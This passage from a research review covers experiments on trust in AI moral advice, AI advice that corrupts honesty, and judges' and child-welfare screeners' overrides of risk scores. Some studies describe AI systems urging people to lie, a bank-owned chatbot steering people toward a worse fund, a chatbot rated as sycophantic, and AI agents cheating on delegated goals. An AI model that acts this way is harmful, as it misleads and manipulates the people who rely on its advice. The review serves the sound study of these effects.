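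Neither study found that utilitarian advice significantly increased people's aversion to AI (p = 0.06 and p = 0.13), though the abstract might give that impression. In the second study, advice to kill lowered trust in a human more than trust in an AI, after controlling for agreement. People start out trusting an AI less than a human, but the AI seems to lose less of their trust when it recommends harming someone. Myers and Everett see a possible benefit, since an AI could raise options that a human adviser would be reluctant to mention, but the same leniency would also help an AI that gave bad advice.

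### What people expect a machine to recommend

People may be more lenient with the AI because they expect it to be utilitarian. In the second study, participants were more surprised when it was not. The last of the four studies, with 377 people, tested this expectation without labelling the advisers. In the scenario, a gunman tells a man that he must kill one colleague at random or a bomb will kill everyone in the building. Killing the colleague saves five others in the original version and about 1,000 in one variant. In another variant, the person deciding is a woman.

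Participants saw the verdicts of four advisers. One always recommended the killing, one never did, one recommended it only to save 1,000 people, and one recommended it only when the decision-maker was a woman. The researchers then said that at least one adviser was an AI and asked which was most likely to be an AI. Nearly half of participants (48.5%) picked the adviser that always recommended killing, almost twice the 25% expected from guessing. Participants most often picked the adviser that never recommended killing as the human (38.2%).

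Participants put the most trust in the adviser that never recommended killing. They agreed about as much with the adviser that made an exception to save 1,000 people, but they trusted it less, and not significantly more than the one that always recommended killing. Apparently, people want a moral adviser to be predictable and trust it less when it changes its verdict, even for a reason that many of them accept. Myers and Everett warn that this could tempt developers to build advisers that people trust rather than ones that give good advice.

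An earlier experiment with robots also found that distrust depends on the recommendation. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people rated humans as more trustworthy than robots when the adviser recommended doing nothing (4.2 against 3.6 on a scale up to 7). When the adviser recommended acting, people did not rate humans as more trustworthy, and they rated the robot as more capable.

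Myers and Everett found one form of distrust that persisted even when participants agreed with the AI's advice. In the first two studies, people who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree again on another problem, but people who agreed with an AI were less inclined to expect this. The effect was weak in the first study (a coefficient of 0.10, p = 0.03) and stronger in the second (0.19, p < 0.001).

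This would help protect people from an adviser that earns trust on ordinary cases and then misuses it. But participants saw only one recommendation from each adviser, so they were predicting how they would respond to more advice. In the experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, people rejected an AI's advice less often as they made more decisions with it.

### Verdicts that clash with existing beliefs

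Whether people agreed with the advice predicted their trust much better than whether the adviser was human. Judging by the test statistics from Myers and Everett, agreement explained 4 to 24 times as much of the variation in trust, depending on the type of dilemma. Much of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be disagreement with their advice.

Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested this with politically charged cases. Across three preregistered experiments, 804 people read about a reliable AI that had found an unusual pattern in someone's decisions. In one scenario, a loan manager rejects an unusual number of mortgage applications from same-sex couples, and in another, a judge rules against polluting companies unusually often. The researchers expected liberals to welcome the first finding and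 conservatives the second. Participants rated whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was fair.

Participants gave higher ratings when the AI's finding suited their politics, even after Liu and Moore accounted for general attitudes to AI, which also affected ratings. The pattern held in the third experiment, where they measured people's views on the particular issues rather than their overall politics.

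Some of this is reasonable, because whether a statistic calls for an investigation depends partly on values. A participant could accept that the judge rules against polluters unusually often and still see nothing to investigate. The differences in trust and fairness are harder to defend, because the AI did the same job in every scenario and the researchers had described it as reliable. People seem to have judged the machine partly by whether they liked its answer. They might judge a human auditor the same way, but the experiments did not test this.

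This kind of resistance doesn't reliably separate good advice from bad. Reviewers would reject advice that conflicts with their values, whether it is good or bad, and accept bad advice that fits their values.

What happens when people have no firm view is harder to predict. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani's *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) reports that participants called it neither good nor bad to refuse to help someone known for not helping others. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes a later comparison of human and AI judgements of this case.

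In the first experiment, a manager judged an employee who had refused to help a selfish colleague. Participants accepted the judgement about as readily from an AI manager as from a human one. In the second experiment, participants saw two managers give opposite verdicts. They preferred the AI's verdict when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They had no clear preference when the human approved and the AI condemned it, or when both managers were human or both were AIs.

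The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal seems to endorse retaliation, whereas an AI seems only to apply a rule. A simpler possibility is that people slightly prefer lenient verdicts, since participants in the first experiment were somewhat less accepting of negative ones, and also slightly prefer AI when they compare it directly with a human. These preferences would add up when the AI was the lenient manager and cancel out when it was the harsh one. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to moral judgement by machines.

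### When people can read the advice

The advisers in Myers and Everett's studies gave a verdict and one stock sentence, whereas chatbots usually write more and address the details of a case. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters and gave it one of Appiah's replies as a style example.

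In a pilot, people who did not know who wrote each answer found the AI's more useful in 57% of choices. A panel of academics and clergy chose the AI's answer 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, too few to show a preference. The main experiment randomly assigned 642 people to three groups.

| What participants saw | What they were asked | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
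| Both answers, with their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that the aversion shrinks substantially once people see how good the advice is. But they acknowledge that the question changed along with the information. A person can find ChatGPT's answer to one letter more useful and still prefer to take their problems to a human. The comparison also can't show whether individuals changed their minds, because each group contained different people. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, wrongly reports that participants who were resistant at first became more accepting.

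The comparison between the last two groups is much cleaner, because only the labels differed. Naming the sources reduced the share of people who chose the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. This aversion was small compared with the preference for human advice among people who saw only the dilemma. The aversion also varied with the advice. On four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its answer. In those cases, Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answer was more abstract.

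In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They did not prefer the human justifications overall, and they favoured the AI's in especially difficult moral cases. But they agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever had written them.

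Garcia and colleagues call this a systematic anti-AI bias. The Wharton experiment supports that reading because its researchers randomly chose which participants saw the true sources. In Garcia's study, however, participants guessed the sources themselves, and someone who dislikes a justification may therefore guess that a machine wrote it. Cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" influenced both what participants guessed and whether they agreed, and participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning. Some of the apparent bias against AI could therefore be a dislike of arguments that sound like an AI's.

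### From stated distrust to decisions

Myers and Everett recorded participants' judgments of the dilemma before showing them the advice, but not afterward. Their studies therefore show how people feel about an adviser that disagrees with them, but not how often they change their judgment to match its advice.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a journal's summary of a study with 6,896 participants in 12 countries, reports that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Yet they tended to shift their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The summary gives no effect sizes or figures for individual countries, and it does not compare this shift with the one a human adviser produced. Without that comparison, the shift does not show that people disregarded their distrust,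 since they might have moved three points towards a human's advice and only two towards an AI's.

An earlier comparison of India with richer countries suggests that trust varies more between cultures than behaviour does. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, people in India had more confidence in the ability of human experts, while people in OECD countries had more confidence in the ability of the AI. Both groups relied about equally on human and AI experts.

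High trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants make a real donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups. Advice might still have raised some people's donations and lowered others', or the chatbot might mostly have endorsed what people already meant to do. The AI may have been rated as more trustworthy here because Cheung compared it with another person in conversation, whereas Myers and Everett compared it with a trained expert.

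People's opinion of the particular advice may predict whether they follow it better than their stated distrust of machines does. Wolff found that people were more likely to revise an initial judgement if they rated the advice as helpful, though the decision may have influenced the rating. Belief in the adviser's competence also seems to matter, as it did for the drone operators and for Tolmeijer's participants. A reviewer can sincerely say that machines should not make moral judgements and still accept a machine's recommendation because it seems better informed about the case.

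Stated distrust probably does predict whether people will consult a machine about a moral problem. The Wharton participants who saw only the dilemma mostly preferred a human expert. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that more religious people are more open to moral advice from AI, mainly because they tend to seek moral guidance from many sources. More than half of people who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family, according to a poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, reported in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026).

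People who distrust machines can choose not to ask a chatbot about a family quarrel, but a bail judge or child-welfare screener usually can't avoid the system their employer has installed. Their distrust can protect others only if it changes what they do after they see the recommendation. The label's seven-point effect in the Wharton experiment suggests that distrust changes behavior fairly little, although those participants were judging someone else's letter and had no decision to make.

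## Advice to lie or gain at others' expense

People have a reason to follow advice that would make them richer, whether or not they trust the adviser. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) paid people according to how they reported a number that only they could see. An AI's advice to lie made them lie more, but its advice to be honest did not detectably make them lie less.

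### A die that nobody else sees

Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of 1 paid £0.50, a report of 2 paid £1, and so on up to £3 for a 6. Only one participant in ten, chosen at random, received this money, so reporting a 1 as a 6 was worth £0.25 on average.

A single report of 6 doesn't show that someone lied, since honest people roll a 6 one time in six. In a large group, if everyone tells the truth, the average report should be close to 3.5 and about 16.7% of reports should be sixes. Higher figures show that some people lied, but not which ones. Researchers therefore can't calculate a reversal rate and have to measure the effect of advice by comparing groups.

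The researchers recruited 367 people to write the advice. Some could earn £3 if a reader of their text reported honestly, and the rest could earn it if a reader reported a 6. Readers did not know about these bonuses. The writers had to produce at least 50 words and could not mention any numbers, so nobody could write "report a six". The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on the honest and the dishonest texts separately to produce new advice of each kind. Coders screened all the advice for coherence and clarity, and the researchers drew 20 texts at random from each of the four kinds (honest and dishonest, human and AI). This made the human and AI texts comparable in quality, but it also means that humans had checked the AI's advice before readers saw it.

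The main experiment had 1,817 participants in nine groups of about 200. One group got no advice. The other eight read honest or dishonest advice written by a person or by GPT-J, and either were or were not told its source. The table shows the results for the groups that were not told the source.

| Advice | Average report | Share of sixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| Be honest (GPT-J) | 4.01 | 21.9% |
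| Be honest (human) | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| Lie (GPT-J) | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Lie (human) | 4.59 | 38.9% |
| *Expected if everyone is honest* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

GPT-J's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.89), or about 0.4 standard deviations. Human advice to lie had almost the same effect. When asked afterwards who had written their advice, 401 of 803 participants guessed correctly, no better than chance.

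Most of the lies seem to have been modest. If every liar had reported a 6, the 32.4% of sixes after GPT-J's dishonest advice would mean that about 19% of the group lied, because 0.19 + 0.81 × 1/6 is about 0.324. But the average report would then have been only

0.19 × 6 + 0.81 × 3.5 = 3.98

and it was 4.60. Many people must have told smaller lies, such as reporting a 5 after rolling a 2.

The average stayed at 4.62 when the researchers named GPT-J as the source of the dishonest advice. This is a weak test of disclosure, because they had told the other participants that there was a 50% chance an AI had written their advice. A better test compares only participants who knew the source, who reported an average of about 4.62 after the AI's advice to lie and 4.59 after a human's, according to the published regression. An earlier version of the paper, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*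 (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), reached the same conclusion with 1,572 participants, but it is not an independent replication.

### Why honest advice had so little effect

One explanation is that people who are tempted to cheat want an excuse, which advice to lie gives them and advice to be honest does not.

Advice might also signal what other people do or approve of. Participants who knew the source of their advice rated lying in the game as more justifiable after dishonest advice than after honest advice (41 versus 28 out of 100), and as more common (76 versus 67). These ratings fit both explanations. Participants gave them after the die roll, and Leib and colleagues warn that people may have decided to lie and then adjusted their opinions to match.

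If people treat advice as evidence of how others behave, advice to be honest should have reduced lying, unless readers did not believe it. They may not have, since even those who had read such advice thought lying in the game was common.

Participants do not seem to have excused their lying by blaming the adviser. On a scale from 0 (I am fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), their average answer was 28, with little difference between human and AI advisers. People who thought lying was common or justifiable reported higher numbers in the task, but people who shared responsibility with the adviser did not.

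The asymmetry may also have arisen because there was little lying for honest advice to prevent. Without advice, the average report was 3.99, so perfect honesty would have lowered it by only 0.49, while dishonest advice could have raised it by up to 2.01. The effect of GPT-J's advice to lie (0.61) was larger than the biggest effect honest advice could have had.

The estimate for honest advice is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.28 to an increase of 0.31, so GPT-J's honest advice could have removed more than half of the excess over 3.5 without the experiment detecting it. I would therefore trust the finding that dishonest advice works much more than the finding that honest advice doesn't. A game in which most people lie without any advice would be a fairer test of honest advice.

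Wolff found nearly the opposite pattern in hypothetical dilemmas, where advice to be generous changed more minds than advice to be selfish. But Wolff's participants had no money at stake, so choosing the generous option cost them nothing.

### An algorithm that imitates criminals

People might be more careful if they had a specific reason to doubt the adviser. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Zombies in the Loop?* with hypothetical choices between friendship and duty. In one, a recruiter chooses between a friend and a stranger who is better suited to the job. In the others, a prosecutor decides whose firm to raid and a health official decides who gets the next place on a kidney waiting list. The adviser said either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable, and participants marked their choice on a slider. Unlike the die rollers, they received the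 same payment, $1.25, whatever they chose.

Across three experiments, the researchers varied what participants knew about the adviser. They analysed the answers of 1,593 people, after excluding about a fifth of recruits because they failed a comprehension question.

| Adviser | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
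| Impartial human | 43% | 23% | 20 points |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
| Algorithm working on an unknown basis | 32% | 21% | 11 points |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 21 points |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | −1 point |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice but followed the algorithm's about as much as an impartial human's, even though the algorithm imitated criminals. Krügel and colleagues conclude that transparency about training data doesn't protect people who fail to use the information, and recommend better digital literacy.

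The contrast between the criminal and the algorithm is less certain than it looks because participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The researchers ran all the sessions with the algorithm first and those with the human criminal afterwards. Men made up about 40% of the algorithm group and 63% of the criminal group. The contrast remained when the researchers adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes, but the groups could also have differed in ways they did not measure.

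This problem does not affect the finding that people followed the criminal-trained algorithm at all, because its advice for or against the friend was random. Participants may not have understood that an algorithm reproduces the flaws of the people it imitates. They had also read that the algorithm was meant to tell users whether favouring a friend was ethically acceptable, which may have sounded like an endorsement by whoever had installed it.

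About a quarter of participants said that they would have judged differently without the advice, which the researchers find strikingly low. But by the same reasoning as for the trolley problem, a gap of 11 to 21 points implies that the algorithms' advice reversed only about 5 to 11 decisions in 100, if nobody decided against the advice out of spite. Even allowing for people who moved along the slider without changing sides, a quarter does not seem obviously too low.

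The experiments also had no group without advice, so they can't test the excuse explanation's prediction that permission to favour a friend influences people more than a reminder of their duty.

### Bad advice that costs the person who takes it

A recent experiment with a chatbot suggests that people can also disregard an openly stated conflict of interest. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every case. Participants earned more if they chose the better fund, but it was not immediately obvious which one that was, according to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot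 was just as influential when participants read that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice.

In the fund experiment, human advisers with a financial incentive were significantly less effective than the chatbot, but in the die-rolling experiment, human and AI advice worked equally well. GPT-J wrote one short text per reader in that older experiment, whereas a current chatbot can hold a conversation, so the result may understate how persuasive AI advice to lie would be now. The fund experiment does not settle this, because choosing the worse fund is a mistake, not a moral lapse. It does show that people will follow bad advice even when they aren't looking for an excuse, if they can't easily tell that it is bad.

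In *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), participants played a version of the trust game for real money, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another. They relied too much on AI advice, following it even when it contradicted both their own assessment and the information they had about the situation. This often led to inefficient outcomes for the participants and also had undesired effects on third parties.

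Greed cannot easily explain losses people inflict on themselves. If a firm worries that employees use a machine as cover for selfish choices, it would need to change their incentives. This would not help employees who trust the machine more than their own correct judgement.

### When the reviewer profits from the machine's mistake

Human review relies on the reviewer wanting to stop a harmful decision. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) examined what happens when the reviewer would gain from allowing it.

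One study used a power-to-take game, in which one player can take any part of another player's 10 units of money. In the versions with an algorithm, both the player and the algorithm made a request, and the lower of the two took effect. Suppose the algorithm requests 8 units. A player who sees this and requests 3 saves the other person 5 units, while a player who requests 8 approves the algorithm's decision and takes the 8 units.

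When players made their request first and the algorithm could only reduce it, they asked for about as much as when another human could reduce it. When players saw the algorithm's request first, those who knew it would not limit their own request asked for more, according to the seminar slides by Ostermaier and colleagues. They took advantage of the algorithm's bad decisions instead of correcting them.

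The researchers infer that people should make such decisions first and then have the machine check them. This is appealing when self-interest is the problem, since an algorithm gains nothing from taking the money. It would work less well if the algorithm's designers profited from the larger requests.

It is also unclear why players asked for more. The algorithm's request may have made taking a lot seem acceptable, as advice to lie might do, or it may only have made them think of a high number. Players who know that a high request will take effect also have more to gain by making one. A version in which players could see that a random number generator had chosen the limit would help to distinguish these explanations.

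Handing the whole decision to a machine can make people even less honest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found that people cheated more when they delegated to an AI than when they decided for themselves. They cheated more if they could give the AI a general goal, or choose its training data, than if they had to specify its rules. A vague goal lets someone profit from a lie without asking for one. This gives them more deniability than an adviser can, since the die rollers still had to enter the false number themselves.

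### Does following advice soften the punishment?

An excuse is more useful if other people accept it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let 633 Americans punish people who had made a selfish choice with or without advice.

Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points (worth £4) and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. Evaluators then learned each decision-maker's choice and the advice's recommendation and source, but did not see its wording. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. The researchers carried out these punishments for a randomly chosen tenth of the evaluators.

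Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.3 if the person had followed selfish advice and 6.1 if the person had rejected generous advice. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, or 13p. Even after punishment, someone who followed selfish advice would keep about 87 points on average, compared with about 53 for someone who rejected it and chose generously.

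Evaluators even punished generous people more if they had gone against selfish advice (2.2 points) than if they had received no advice (1.9 points). The difference is tiny, but it suggests that some people dislike it when others defy advice, regardless of its content.

It made almost no difference whether the selfish advice came from GPT-4 (4.33 points) or a human (4.35), and the estimate rules out a gap of more than about a third of a point. When someone followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (38 against 36 out of 100), but they did not pay to act on this. Myers and Everett's participants, by contrast, said they would blame someone more for following an AI than for following a trained expert. Expressing blame cost them nothing, however, and the human advisers in the GPT-4 study were ordinary participants rather than experts.

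The evaluators also knew what the system had advised, which outsiders rarely learn. A rejected loan applicant usually can't find out whether the bank's system recommended approval. If such recommendations were on record and someone checked them, an employee who overrode fair advice for personal gain could expect harsher treatment than one who had received no advice, which might deter some employees from doing so.

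## Judges and child-welfare screeners who overrule risk scores

Many courts and child-protection agencies record what a system advised and what the official then did, and these records show that trained people often override their systems. Call screeners around Pittsburgh declined to investigate about a third of the cases that their system had labelled as mandatory investigations. Judges in Virginia sent more than half of the offenders whom their system had recommended for alternatives to jail or prison to serve time anyway. These figures don't show whether the rejected advice was good or bad.

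A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, based on someone's records, such as past arrests or earlier reports to a child-welfare agency. Some agencies give officials only the score, while others attach a recommendation, such as requiring bail above a certain score. Officials usually see the score before they decide, so most of these studies can't measure how often officials reverse an initial decision after seeing it. The bad scores in these studies came from technical faults or ordinary prediction errors, not deliberate attempts to mislead.

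### A fault in the scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that someone will report the family again or that the agency will remove a child from the home. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a screener can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

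The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros for parts of a family's history that should have counted. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those that the law required the agency to investigate. Most of the errors were small.

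Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that the tool had labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled because of the fault. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and less than 34% of the correct ones, which shows some discernment. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families, though some of these probably needed an investigation anyway, since screeners investigated about 45% of all reports.

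Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of the families, compared with about 30% of other families with scores in that range. Among the families they visited, investigators then accepted more than half of those with scores that were too low for services, but only 15% of the others. Screeners treated scores that were too high much like correct ones, except at the top of the scale.

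Participants in the drone study had only their memory to check the robot against, but the screeners heard about each call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped, as did the screeners' experience of making these decisions before the tool existed.

However, screeners who ignored the tool would have produced much of the same pattern. The correct score summarises records that screeners can read, so decisions made from the records alone would match the correct score better than the faulty one. Some evidence suggests that screeners did pay attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, with a sharp jump in the first month.

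Among those same cases, however, screeners investigated about as many when the tool showed a score that was far too low as when it showed the right one. If high scores had caused the jump, it should not have appeared among families with wrongly low scores. Perhaps their cases looked more serious in other ways.

The families with wrong scores also differed from the rest, because a false zero changes the score only for a family with the history in question. The researchers recalculated the scores from records that may have changed since the call. If an investigation added to a family's record, the "correct" score could be higher because the screener had decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

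### Better decisions without following the score

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers meet each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 but got no recommendation. The score was based mainly on the family's history. The workers also knew the new allegation, which was not used in the score. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children.

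Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose teams could not. This estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. An index combining six kinds of admission associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046).

The tool changed which children the teams chose to investigate within each range of scores. Comparing only decisions with scores would miss this, because the teams investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool, and they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm when the team had seen the score. This was clearest among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, the cases where workers departed furthest from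 the score. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool but only 0.1 above average with it (p = 0.07).

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the tool did mention changes over time and family structure slightly more often in their discussion notes. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule did not do detectably better than the teams with the tool.

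### Leniency towards young offenders

The Colorado workers knew things that the model did not. Judges in Virginia departed from their scores partly because they had a different aim.

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Offenders with low scores got a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, but judges had the final say. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and below the cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for an alternative were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, although they followed it less than half the time.

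Judges departed from the scores most systematically for young defendants, whose age gave them high scores. Relative to older defendants, their chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points and their sentences rose by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

Stevenson and Doleac connect judges' overrides for young defendants to a long tradition of leniency toward young people, who are considered less culpable. The disagreement is therefore largely about values. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence is undeserved. If sentencing aimed only to prevent crime, many of these overrides would be mistakes, but it has other aims too.

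The scores shifted some prison terms from low-risk to high-risk offenders without changing the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety. The judges' leniency towards young people explains part of this result. Another reason may be that reoffending is hard to predict, since even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in it.

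### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Some of the Virginia judges' departures are harder to defend. Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

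This resembles selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

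In the first experiment, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, which the researchers interpret as a lack of automation bias. This test is narrow because people who gave too much weight to both advisers would produce the same result.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened whether the prediction came from the human expert or the algorithm, so the problem does not seem specific to machines.

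The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have recognised what the experiment was about and answered accordingly, in which case the result tells us less about how they behave at work.

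A reviewer who follows an automated system's advice selectively can override many of its recommendations and still approve the discriminatory ones. This is also a concern for recruiters and loan officers who supervise such systems.

A score can also counteract a stereotype. In the Colorado trial, teams without the tool were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. Teams that could see the scores investigated both groups at similar rates. The result is encouraging, but it is uncertain because only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

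### A bail judge with and without recommendations

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how often a judge's decisions differed from recommendations based on risk scores when the judge had not seen them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial as the first field experiment of its kind. In a random half of first hearings after an arrest, the court received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without paying anything.

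The researchers also calculated the recommendation for the hearings in which the judge did not see it. The table uses the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analyses interim data from one judge.

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
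| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| All | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the judge goes against the recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that is the rate for hearings in which the judge had not seen them. The actual override rate was 24.5%. If seeing a recommendation never pushed the judge away from it, the judge gave way in about

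(30.1 − 24.5) / 30.1 = 19%

of disagreements. Sampling error leaves room for anything from about 6% to 32%, but even the top of that range is well below the 58–67% in the drone study.

It is harder to tell whether the judge gave way in the right cases, because nobody can observe whether a person given cash bail would have committed a crime if released without it. Random assignment helps because the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both groups of hearings. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. So if the share who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble is two percentage points higher in one group, the share given unnecessary cash bail must be two points lower.

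Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The results were similar when they analyzed cash bail and release recommendations separately, so there is no sign that seeing a recommendation helped the judge choose the right ones to override.

Following all of the algorithm's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The data favour the judge over the algorithm if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime, and are inconclusive otherwise.

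In the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, which covers all the cases, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the recommendations changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court could see the scores and 58% when it could not. Outcomes did not change. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the scores and 27% without them, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly.

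Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations, that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If the second explanation is right, even excellent overrides could hardly have reduced crime or missed court dates.

### Same override rate, different results

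Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them bad, and two judges each override 30. The first judge rejects 16 bad recommendations and 14 good ones, so 18 decisions end up wrong. The second overrides at random and rejects about 6 bad ones and 24 good ones, so about 38 decisions end up wrong, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

Real judges differ in much the same way. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. It compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. For example, a judge who released 70% of defendants would be compared with a rule that released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. If more of the judge's released defendants missed court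 or were arrested again than under the rule, the judge's overrides had made things worse.

When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges studied did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

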